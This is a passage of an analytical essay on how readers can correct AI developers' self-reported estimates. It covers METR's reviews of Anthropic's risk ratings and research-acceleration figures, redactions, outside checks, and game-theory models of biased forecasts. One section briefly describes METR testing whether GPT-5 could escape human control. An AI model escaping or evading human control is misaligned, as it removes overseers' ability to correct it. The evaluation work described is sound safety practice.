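A single missing answer hardly changes the result. The answer options were a bigger problem, because the lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%, so even 16 such answers couldn't support a rating of "very low".

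The survey also nudged people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic told them in the opening line that it would use the survey to rule a higher safety level in or out, and in the table with the crucial question it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". It followed up only with people whose answers suggested more danger, and not with anyone who had ticked the reassuring box by mistake, so the follow-up could reduce the number of worrying answers but not increase it.

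All these flaws made the risk look lower, which resembles bias, but they come from one short survey, so they are closer to one error than to four independent ones. There is also a fairly innocent explanation. The people who wrote the questions probably did not expect Opus 4.6 to replace their colleagues and gave little thought to respondents who did, and it was sensible to ask whether five unexpected answers came from a misreading. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations but had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. METR knew about the missing answer only because Anthropic had disclosed it.

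METR accepted Anthropic's "very low" risk rating because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been public for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. The rating seems to have been right, so checking it against the outcome would not have revealed how weak Anthropic's argument was.

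METR thought Anthropic had summarised its other evidence fairly, and in March METR (2026) had found the evidence in a separate report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk generally clear. But one objection METR made to the February argument soon became important. Anthropic had ruled out full automation of research, but METR argued that AI could speed up research enormously without it. The dangers Anthropic was worried about could still arise if AI wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

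### Just below 2 in August

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...", the speedup at which its own policy would impose new obligations. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) and other press coverage repeated the claim. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "low", though *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* noted that the company now sounded less sure of that rating.

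The private version that METR read was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that the figures for one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

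The public statement was true if the central estimate was right, but readers couldn't tell whether "not yet by a factor of 2" meant 1.2 or 1.97. If the estimate was 1.97 and its errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, which would be precise for this subject, there would be about a 46% chance that the true factor was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would reduce that chance, but hardly enough to justify a flat "not yet".

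METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by then. METR did not say that Anthropic had probably crossed it.

An estimate just on the convenient side of a limit deserves suspicion, as when euro governments forecast deficits right at the 3% limit. Anthropic had a motive to put its estimate below the threshold, since crossing it would have brought expensive security work and more outside review. It could also have had ordinary reasons for not giving a more exact figure. The policy requires a yes-or-no answer, the best estimate supported "no", and more precision might have revealed something about its research to competitors. A company determined to hide its doubts would not have put them in a document for METR,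 but Anthropic left the sentence readers most needed out of the public version.

The policy makes the omission more serious, because Anthropic meets the threshold if it merely expects a doubled pace. So in August, the future pace mattered as well as the current one. A company already close to a doubled pace, with models that keep improving, should find it hard to say that it doesn't expect to get there.

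### What METR measured

METR also made its own estimate. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models during the work. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

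The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR measured how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 and divided that by how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. For example, if the index used to rise by 10 points a year, a factor of 1.9 means it now rises by 19. METR included models that Anthropic had never released, and could date them by the day most employees got access to them.

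| METR's estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index, which matter a lot. The index has no natural unit, so comparing a ten-point gain in 2026 with one in 2024 requires an assumption about how much harder one benchmark is than another. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

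METR said the lower figure of 1.4 might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR also warned that Anthropic might have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest one the company sustained before AI was helping much, so doubling the pace of a slow period might still leave it well below the threshold of twice that fastest pace.

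METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, the guess implies that the pace would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. METR thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration.

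Most of the team agreed that the pace had roughly doubled. Their case is strongest for well-specified tasks with gradable answers, and less clear for messier work. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still considered the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

METR's figure would support Anthropic's more strongly if METR had gathered the data itself. But METR used Anthropic's scores, records and staff, so an error in the records could affect both estimates. European Commission forecasts picked up errors in the same way from the finance ministries that supplied their information.

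Outside forecasts were no more accurate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either. Anthropic had put the factor at 1.5 or more in its documentation for one model, about six weeks before METR published, and at around 1.7 for a later model. Lowering Anthropic's figures because the company was preparing to sell shares would have moved them further from METR's result.

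### The redacted evidence

Readers have to take a lot of METR's judgement on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen but not describe them. The removed evidence includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, details of what might slow the research down, and forecasts for future models.

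Anthropic told METR it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

This explanation is plausible. Rivals would want to know which of Anthropic's methods work, and anyone who fears a race between AI developers has a reason not to publish them. Withholding them also protects Anthropic's business, and outside readers can't separate the two motives because both would lead to the same redactions. The redactions probably weren't meant to make progress look slower, since Anthropic allowed METR to publish a conclusion that reflected badly on its August report. METR said that much of the hidden evidence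 was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might have started new disputes as well as settling existing ones.

During the work, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not reached a conclusion on that division. The cancellation leaves an important claim about the company's priorities unchecked, whatever the reason. METR also disclosed that one of its team members had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

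### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic changed its public position quickly. In August the factor was not yet 2. On 2 November the company told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

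The day after METR published its assessment, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. She thought the published findings met both conditions in Anthropic's policy, a doubled pace and a plausible link to AI.

Part of the change in wording reflects progress, since Anthropic had newer models in November than in July. When METR added Anthropic's latest internal models, the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9. But Anthropic's private estimate was already just below 2 in August, so its public wording seems to have changed more than its beliefs.

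Outside review may have caused the change. Anthropic had to read METR's findings to redact them, so it probably knew the main conclusion when it wrote "may imminently meet". Legal concerns may also have contributed. American courts have sometimes found it misleading to warn investors that something may happen when it already has, so using "may" is legally risky for a company whose reviewer is about to publish.

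Anthropic met the threshold on the basis of an expectation, so it also didn't have to say when its pace had doubled, or whether it had doubled before the August report. This was convenient for Anthropic, but the rule allowed it, and Anthropic took on the obligations without waiting for better data. We can't tell from the dates which of these reasons mattered most.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

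Much of what AI companies report about acceleration comes from asking their staff how much faster they work. METR had reason to distrust the answers in the February survey because of an experiment it had run in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers who worked on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

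The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Economists and AI researchers were even further off, predicting savings of nearly 40%.

None of these people gained from overestimating the time saved, so the error looks like sincere optimism. Perhaps people find it less tiring to wait for an AI and correct its work than to write everything themselves, and they mistake less effort for less time. An AI company's staff could make the same mistake without thinking about the share price.

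The result does not show that AI slows programmers down today. The tools have improved greatly since early 2025, and the participants were experts on their own code, so they had less to gain from help than newcomers would. METR had difficulty repeating the experiment later that year because many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour (METR 2026). Between 30% and 50% of them said they were withholding some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI.

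Selection biased this trial too, but in the opposite direction from usual, even though a randomised trial is normally the best correction for a flattering survey. The keenest users stayed away, so the trial missed the tasks where AI helped them most and probably underestimated the benefit. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives the result as a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times and treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound.

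Surveys continue to produce larger numbers. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that the median participant in one of its surveys claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Working faster does not necessarily increase the value of the work by as much, and the median estimates for value were between 1.4 and 2 times. Participants also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time the programmers in METR's experiment were working more slowly with it. The survey asked different people a different question, so the comparison doesn't refute their estimates, but it suggests that some of the benefit they remember did not occur.

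### Twelve times the work and twice the progress

In October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated in emoji polls on the company's chat that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast.

The two figures measure different things, so in principle both could be right. In Cotra's simple model, a company's progress comes from computing power and better algorithms, and researchers mainly improve the algorithms. In Anthropic's example, each improves threefold in an ordinary year, so effective computing power grows ninefold. At double pace, it grows 81-fold in a year. If computing power still only triples, the algorithms must improve 27-fold, which would ordinarily take three years.

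Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra's model gives equal weight to their labour and the computing power for experiments, so progress on algorithms rises only with the square root of labour. Tripling the rate of progress without more computing power would take nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gets a range of four to nine times. She adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and guesses that the figure is now about ten.

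That is surprisingly close to 12, as Cotra says, but the match depends on the weights her model gives to labour and computing power. If labour counted for twice as much as computing power, researchers would need to do only about five times as much work.

The staff had good reason to feel faster. One researcher told METR that programming a single idea used to take them a day or two, so they left some experiments undone. With AI's help they now try far more ideas. But an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for computing power, and running more experiments doesn't guarantee that any will succeed.

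Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, made another rough check using Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as before. Assuming each line was as good as the old ones, every economic model he tried implied that coding tools alone had more than doubled how much a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Anthropic has said that the eightfold figure overstates the gain.

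Anthropic could make its surveys more useful without running a trial. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks the company to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. It also asks how large the company and senior figures such as Jared Kaplan think the speed-up is. If Anthropic doesn't believe its staff are four times as productive, it should say so when it publishes the number.

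### The gap in the filters

After Anthropic found the eleven-month gap in its filters, it retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". Its earlier rating had therefore been too favourable for most of a year.

Negligence is a more likely explanation than deceit, since Anthropic itself revealed the problem. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected the company to disclose them all publicly. He added that this assumes Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst ones.

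Even so, honest mistakes of this kind can bias a company's estimates. When a filter blocks a biology student's homework, the student complains and an engineer looks into it, but nobody complains when the filter lets a dangerous request through. A company that waits for complaints will therefore fix the faults that annoy its customers sooner than the ones that endanger other people, and will overestimate its safeguards.

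### Two checks on OpenAI

OpenAI has also let outsiders examine its estimates. Before the company released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR tested whether the model could escape human control or greatly speed up AI research, and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in either of these ways. The model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours, far short of what METR thought such a catastrophe would require.

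A test result can mislead if, for example, the company has a much stronger version of the model that the evaluator never sees. METR therefore gave OpenAI a list of questions about matters METR couldn't check from outside. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident in its results. This part of the check still depended on OpenAI answering truthfully.

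The same month, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. To estimate what a malicious user might achieve, OpenAI first trained a version to be as dangerous as possible. It concluded that even this version fell short of its "High" threshold in biology and cybersecurity. METR (2025) gave input on the risk assessment. This was a good time to ask for criticism, because OpenAI can't take back a model once people have downloaded it.

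## How much should a reader correct a developer's estimate?

METR sent a team into Anthropic for eleven weeks, but most readers have only the published estimate, the developer's track record and perhaps an outsider's opinion. They can use these to make a rough correction. The calculation depends on whether the developer has forecast a date, forecast a number or called a risk low. The inputs in the examples below are invented unless a source is given.

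### Dates

Planners correct the cost of a new railway by looking at how far similar projects overran. A reader can do much the same with a developer's dates, using the developer's own past forecasts as the reference class:

corrected delay = forecast delay × typical past ratio of actual to forecast time

Suppose a developer has made five forecasts that later came true.

| Forecast delay | Actual delay | Ratio |
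|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 8 months | 0.8 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 1.0 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 1.25 |
| 12 months | 18 months | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 15 months | 2.5 |

The middle ratio is 1.25, so if the developer now expects a new capability in 24 months, the corrected forecast is 30 months. The reader should also keep in mind the range of 19 to 60 months given by the lowest and highest ratios. Even if the next forecast is just like the earlier ones, its ratio has a one in three chance of falling outside the range of the first five.

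The table leaves out forecasts that haven't come true yet, and these are often the worst ones. Say the developer also promised something within 12 months, and 30 months later it still doesn't exist. Its ratio is at least 2.5 and rising. Adding it moves the middle ratio to between 1.25 and 1.5, so the corrected forecast becomes about 33 months. Unfulfilled forecasts are a good reason to use the middle ratio instead of the average, which nobody can calculate until every forecast has come true.

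How much to correct an estimate depends mostly on which past forecasts the reader compares it with. Amodei expected AI to write 90% of the code within six months at most, and at Anthropic it took 14 to 18 months, or 2.3 to 3 times as long. In February 2026 he said that AI would do whole programming jobs in one or two years. Multiplying the two years by the same ratio moves the later date from February 2028 to between late 2030 and early 2032. But the other developers' forecasts that have come true did so roughly on time or early, so the median ratio for the whole group is about 1, which would leave his date unchanged. There are too few cases to be confident in either correction, so a reader does better to widen the range around 2028 than to replace it with a much later date.

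### Numbers that a developer forecasts again and again

A developer that publishes the same kind of number every year gives readers more to work with. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, suggested plotting past outcomes against past forecasts and fitting a straight line:

outcome = *a* + *b* × forecast

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the forecasts need no correction. If *b* is 1 and *a* is −2, they are always about 2 too high. If *b* is below 1, the forecaster exaggerates, so large forecasts are too high and small ones too low. To correct a new forecast, the reader puts it into the equation.

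Their data show why subtracting the average error may not be enough. One group of American business forecasters predicted companies' spending on buildings and equipment for ten years from 1953. The average forecast was $32.0 billion and the average outcome was $32.6 billion, so there was almost no bias on average. But *b* was only 0.605 and *a* was 13.3, so a forecast of $40 billion should have been corrected down to about $37.5 billion, and a forecast of $25 billion up to about $28.4 billion.

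Suppose an AI developer has forecast how many points its best model will gain on an index of ability in each of four years.

| Forecast gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|
| 10 | 13 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 40 | 28 |

The best-fitting line for these results has *a* = 7 and *b* = 0.5. If the developer forecasts a gain of 36 points next year, the equation gives 7 + 0.5 × 36 = 25 points, 11 fewer than the developer's forecast.

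Four years is very little evidence for such a large change. Mincer and Zarnowitz warn that in a small sample even a faultless forecaster will seem to need some correction. One remedy is to make only part of the correction:

share of the correction to make = *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*)

*n* is the number of independent past cases, and *k*, which measures how noisy they are, is the variance of chance misses divided by the variance of bias across forecasters. If chance misses have a standard deviation of 5 points and forecasters' biases have a standard deviation of 2 points, *k* is 25 ÷ 4, or about 6. The formula is meant for a constant bias and is only a rule of thumb for a sloping line.

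With four cases, the reader makes 40% of the correction and lowers the forecast from 36 to 31.6. With 24 cases, the reader makes 80% of it and lowers the forecast to 27.2. If all four cases depended on the same boom, they count as little more than one, and the forecast falls only to about 34.4. Anthropic's revenue projection for the second quarter of 2026 was about 6% too low. On the same assumptions, that one miss would justify raising its next projection by less than 1%.

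Even a good correction leaves most of the error. In the forecasts that Mincer and Zarnowitz studied, bias often accounted for as much as a quarter of the average squared error, but the largest part was usually scatter that no linear correction could remove.

### When a developer says the risk is low

A risk rating gives the reader no number to adjust, but Bayes' rule shows how far it should change the reader's mind:

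chance of high risk after a "low" rating = *pm* ÷ (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*t*)

Here *p* is the reader's initial probability that the risk is high, *m* is how often the developer says "low" when the risk is high, and *t* is how often it says "low" when the risk is low.

Suppose 20 of 100 models have high risk, so the reader starts with a 20% chance that any one of them does. The developer says "low" for 95% of the low-risk models and 70% of the high-risk ones. An outside reviewer also says "low" for 95% of the low-risk models, but for only 30% of the high-risk ones.

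| Statement | Times said of the 20 high-risk models | Times said of the 80 low-risk models | Chance that the risk is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer says "low" | 14 | 76 | 16% |
| Reviewer says "low" | 6 | 76 | 7% |
| Developer says "high" | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Reviewer says "high" | 14 | 4 | 78% |

The developer's reassurance lowers the reader's estimate only from 20% to 16%, because the developer would probably have said the same thing if the risk were high. An admission that the risk is high raises the estimate from 20% to 60%.

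If the developer and the reviewer both say "low" and judge independently, the chance of high risk falls to 5.5%. If the reviewer just repeats the developer's conclusion, it stays at 16%. Most real reviews fall in between, because reviewers do their own analysis but often use the developer's data. If the developer says "low" and an independent reviewer says "high", the chance of high risk rises to 72%.

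The results also depend on the reader's initial estimate. A reader who starts at 2% ends up at about 1.5% after the developer's reassurance and 11% after its admission. Nobody knows the true percentages for any AI developer, so the exact results don't mean much. The calculation is still useful because the reader has to consider how often the developer would say "low" if the risk were high.

### An estimate just under a threshold

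METR put Anthropic's acceleration factor at 1.9 in its main analysis, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is 2. A reader can estimate the chance that the true factor is above 2 by assuming a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve. This suits a ratio because being too high by a factor of two and too low by a factor of two count as equally large errors.

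1. The logarithm of 2.8 ÷ 1.9 is 0.388. The top of a 95% interval is 1.96 standard deviations above the centre, so one standard deviation is 0.388 ÷ 1.96, or 0.198.
2. The logarithm of 2 ÷ 1.9 is 0.051, which is 0.26 standard deviations.
3. A bell curve is more than 0.26 standard deviations above its centre about 40% of the time.

The interval is a little lopsided, and using its whole width instead of the upper half gives 37%. Either way, the chance is roughly four in ten. With the same spread, other central estimates below 2 would give very different chances.

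| Central estimate | Chance that the true factor is above 2 |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | under 1% |
| 1.5 | 7% |
| 1.7 | 21% |
| 1.9 | 40% |
| 1.97 | 47% |

The chance of a crossing that should worry the reader depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose missing a real crossing does four times as much harm as taking precautions too early. Precautions then make sense once the chance of a crossing exceeds one in five (1 ÷ (1 + 4)), which happens at a central estimate of about 1.7. A developer that waits until its central estimate reaches 2 is treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

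That calculation covers honest measurement error. A developer might also choose whichever defensible method puts its estimate below the threshold. Suppose half of the developers whose best estimate is between 2.0 and 2.1 find a reason to publish a figure between 1.9 and 2.0. If best estimates are equally common in the two ranges, then for every 100 figures that belong in the lower range, another 50 are published there that belong in the upper one. A third of the figures published just below the threshold should therefore have been above it. A figure just above the threshold needs no such correction.

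### What if the developer expects the correction?

People who publish forecasts know that readers adjust them, and may publish something different as a result. The discussion so far has left this out by assuming that a developer's estimates are always off by the same amount.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* for cheap talk, which is statements that people can make without expense or penalty and that nobody can check. In their model, an expert knows the true value of some quantity and advises a person who must act on it, but the expert prefers a somewhat different action than that person would. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the expert reveals only the range in which the value lies.

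Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works out the simplest case, which is easy to adapt to AI. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A regulator wants to respond to the true risk, and the developer wants the regulator to respond as though it were 10 points lower. The most the developer can credibly communicate is whether the risk is below 70 ("low") or above 70 ("high"). The regulator responds to "low" as a risk of 35 and to "high" as a risk of 85, the averages of the two ranges. If the true risk is 60, the developer wants a response of 50, so it says "low", because 35 is closer to 50 than 85 is. If the true risk is 70, it wants a response of 60, which is halfway between 35 and 85, so either report suits it equally well.

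| How much lower the developer wants the response to be | Ranges it can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 0 to 53, 53 to 87, and 87 to 100 |
| 10 points | 0 to 70, and 70 to 100 |
| 25 points or more | none |

A more exact statement doesn't help. Suppose a developer wants its risk to seem 10 points lower than it is. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer with a risk of 60 would report 50. If the regulator then added 10 to every report, the developer would report 40. So the reader should treat a rating such as "low" as a wide range instead of correcting it by a fixed amount. In this example, "low" includes risks that most people would call fairly high.

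Having two audiences can make a developer more believable. Wolitzky notes that if a speaker wants one listener to believe a higher number and another to believe a lower one, a public statement can be truthful when private statements to each would not be. This may apply to an AI developer's acceleration factor, since if investors and regulators read the same figure, exaggerating it in either direction could hurt the developer's standing with one of them. That is a reason to trust a public acceleration factor more than a private briefing, but only if the two interests roughly balance. A company about to sell shares may care much more about investors.

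### Exaggeration that fools nobody

Exaggeration may continue even when everybody corrects for it, as Stein (1989) shows in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*. In his model, managers can raise this year's profits by giving up larger profits next year, for example by neglecting customers. Investors can't see them do it, but they know how strong the temptation is and subtract the right amount from reported profits. A manager who stopped would gain nothing, because investors would subtract the same amount from her honest figure. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off cooperating but neither can rely on the other to do so.

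The cost can be large even though nobody is fooled. Suppose investors require a 10% return and treat a tenth of any extra profit as permanent, and a manager plans to sell 10% of her shares soon. Stein's formula implies that she would give up as much as $1.34 next year to report one more dollar today. A manager who planned to keep all her shares would give up no more than $1.10.

Managers are more tempted to inflate the latest figures when investors read more into them. Stein thinks this temptation may be weaker at young companies, because their current profits are a poor guide to their future. That may not hold for AI developers, since people extrapolate years ahead from a single benchmark score or growth rate. His model also suggests that managers inflate what outsiders can't easily check, so a reader should correct "our engineers are four times as productive" more than a revenue figure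 in audited accounts.

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, assumes that lying burdens the speaker, whether through a fine, the effort of falsifying records or a guilty conscience. Speakers still exaggerate, and listeners adjust for it. If listeners expect everyone to overstate by 20%, they will take an honest report of 100 to mean about 83. Speakers exaggerate less when lying burdens them more, so a reader should make a smaller correction to a statement that could lead to a lawsuit than to a remark in an interview.

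Kartik also finds that speakers bunch together at the top of the scale, where they can't exaggerate any further. For a developer that wants to look safe, the top of the scale is the most reassuring rating available, such as "very low" risk. That rating would then include some developers whose risk is low as well as those whose risk is very low. A less flattering rating would be more informative.

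Not all readers make these adjustments. In the American stock market, large investors adjust for analysts' overly favorable recommendations, while small investors tend to take a "buy" at face value. A developer's exaggeration may therefore mislead the public even if professional investors correct for it.

### When the reader can't tell what the developer wants

Some developers may honestly want to inform the public, but an outsider can't easily tell which ones. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, studied this problem with financial analysts, some of whom want to help investors while others want to push up a share price. They found that if investors have any doubt about an analyst's motives, the analyst can't reveal everything to them. Under certain conditions, an honest analyst can convince investors of bad news but never of good news.

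The same asymmetry appeared in the example with 100 models, where a report of "low" changed the reader's estimate by 4 points and a report of "high" changed it by 40. An honest developer with a safe model can't make readers fully believe its report, however carefully it words it. This is unfair to the developer, but readers would be wrong to correct for it by believing every developer. The result also assumes that everyone knows which news is bad for the speaker, which is far from clear when an AI developer warns of danger.

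### What silence reveals

Cheap talk is a poor model of statements that people can check. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the label is blank, they should assume that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller does best to state the true number.

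Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not invent them. He adds that if the buyer has time for only some of the facts, the salesman will present the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one presented. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and publishes the best five. Those five average about 86, while all 20 average 50. A reader can allow for this only if they know that there were 20 tests.

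Silence is weaker evidence of high risk if the developer has another reason for it. Suppose again that the chance of high risk is 20%, and that a developer with a high risk would withhold the key evidence 90% of the time. If developers with a low risk withheld it only 5% of the time, silence would raise the chance of high risk to 82%. If they withheld it 60% of the time to protect trade secrets, silence would raise it only to 27%.

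Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment look more like the second case. The apple seller's buyers also know that the seller has counted the apples, whereas a developer may not have measured a risk at all, so its silence may reflect ignorance rather than bad news. Readers of the assessment at least knew that something was missing, because METR had the right to disclose any redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them.

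### When a correction makes things worse

Guessing at motives can mislead people, which is the most common objection to correcting estimates. The forecasters who expected AI developers to hide high risk ratings and test scores at the end of 2024 did worse because of it. But corrections based on past ratios or fitted lines don't require any guess about motives, because they use only the forecaster's past errors. If those errors show no consistent direction, neither method will change the estimate much.

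Bayes' rule requires a guess about the developer's motives, so the reader should also try the opposite guess. Suppose the developer likes to sound dangerous, and rates 10 of the 20 high-risk models and 16 of the 80 low-risk ones as "high". A "low" rating now leaves a 14% chance of high risk, close to the earlier 16%, but a "high" rating leaves only a 38% chance, down from 60%. In this example, the reader's view of the developer's motives affects how to read a warning much more than how to read a reassurance.

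Insiders also know more than outsiders, and a reader who ignores them loses that knowledge. Suppose an insider's forecasts are 2 points too high on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. Their average squared error is 5 (2² + 1²). An unbiased outsider whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 has an average squared error of 9. The insider is already more accurate, and subtracting 2 points from each of the insider's forecasts reduces their average squared error to 1. So it is usually better to correct an insider's forecast than to replace it with an outsider's.

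A reader can easily correct for the same bias twice. Suppose a developer's staff expect a result in 24 months, and their manager, who knows they are optimistic, publishes a forecast of 30. A reader who multiplies by 1.25 gets 37.5 months, although the manager has already made that correction. To avoid this, the reader should calculate the ratio from past published forecasts and apply it only to published forecasts. That ratio already includes the effects of sincere optimism, strategic misrepresentation and selection, so the reader shouldn't add anything for hype. The reader should still check a developer's claim to have already allowed for its optimism, which is similar to the claim Edinburgh's tram company made about its risk allowance.

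The most serious objection to using past ratios is that AI progress is speeding up. Mincer and Zarnowitz's correction assumes that the forecaster's method and the thing being forecast stay much the same. If AI is now accelerating AI research, past delays may not predict future ones well. Mowshowitz points out that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many people considered far too fast. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

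If the pace of work accelerates, errors in estimating the amount of work change the completion date much less than they would at a constant pace. Suppose a developer forecasts 24 months, assuming a constant pace, and the reader corrects this to 30. If the pace then doubles every year, 24 months of work takes about 15 months and 30 months of work takes about 17, so the correction shrinks from six months to a little over two. Even if the developer had underestimated the work by a factor of 2.5, the result would arrive after 26 months instead of 60.

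However, this adjustment is right only if the developer left the acceleration out of the estimate. Amodei and Clark expect AI to speed up AI research, so their dates probably include it already, and moving them earlier would count it twice. If the acceleration stalls, for example because researchers run short of computing power, their forecasts will be too early by more than their past errors suggest.

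## Which outside checks could discipline AI developers' estimates?

Readers can correct only for errors that are already known. Nobody outside Anthropic could have corrected for the eleven-month gap in its filters, but an outsider with access to the company's records might have found it. Other checks penalize wrong estimates or compare the developer's estimate with someone else's.

| Check | What goes in | Who controls it | Error it could catch | How it can fail |
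|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Internal records, models and interviews | The developer, which grants access and can redact | A public claim rosier than the private evidence | The developer narrows the access or removes the evidence |
| Outside capability tests | Scores on shared tasks | The testing group | Overstated or understated progress | Models outgrow the tasks |
| Scored forecasts | Probabilities with dates | Whoever writes the questions | Habitual overconfidence | The developer picks easy questions |
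| Panels and markets | Outsiders' judgement or money | The organiser or the traders | Optimism found only among insiders | Everyone makes the same mistake, or hardly anyone trades |
| Insurance | Premiums and loss estimates | Insurers | Understated risk of insurable harm | Insurers exclude the worst disasters |
| Securities law | Statements to investors | Shareholders and courts | Flattering claims in a share sale | Only investors can sue |
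| A required second figure | The developer's data and outside assumptions | A regulator or panel | Convenient assumptions | Everyone ignores the second figure |

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with staff-like access at an AI developer. In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let such evaluators in, and Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. The two companies then agreed to rather different terms.

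According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything that bears on safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the evidence to METR and lets METR publish conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that the six can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

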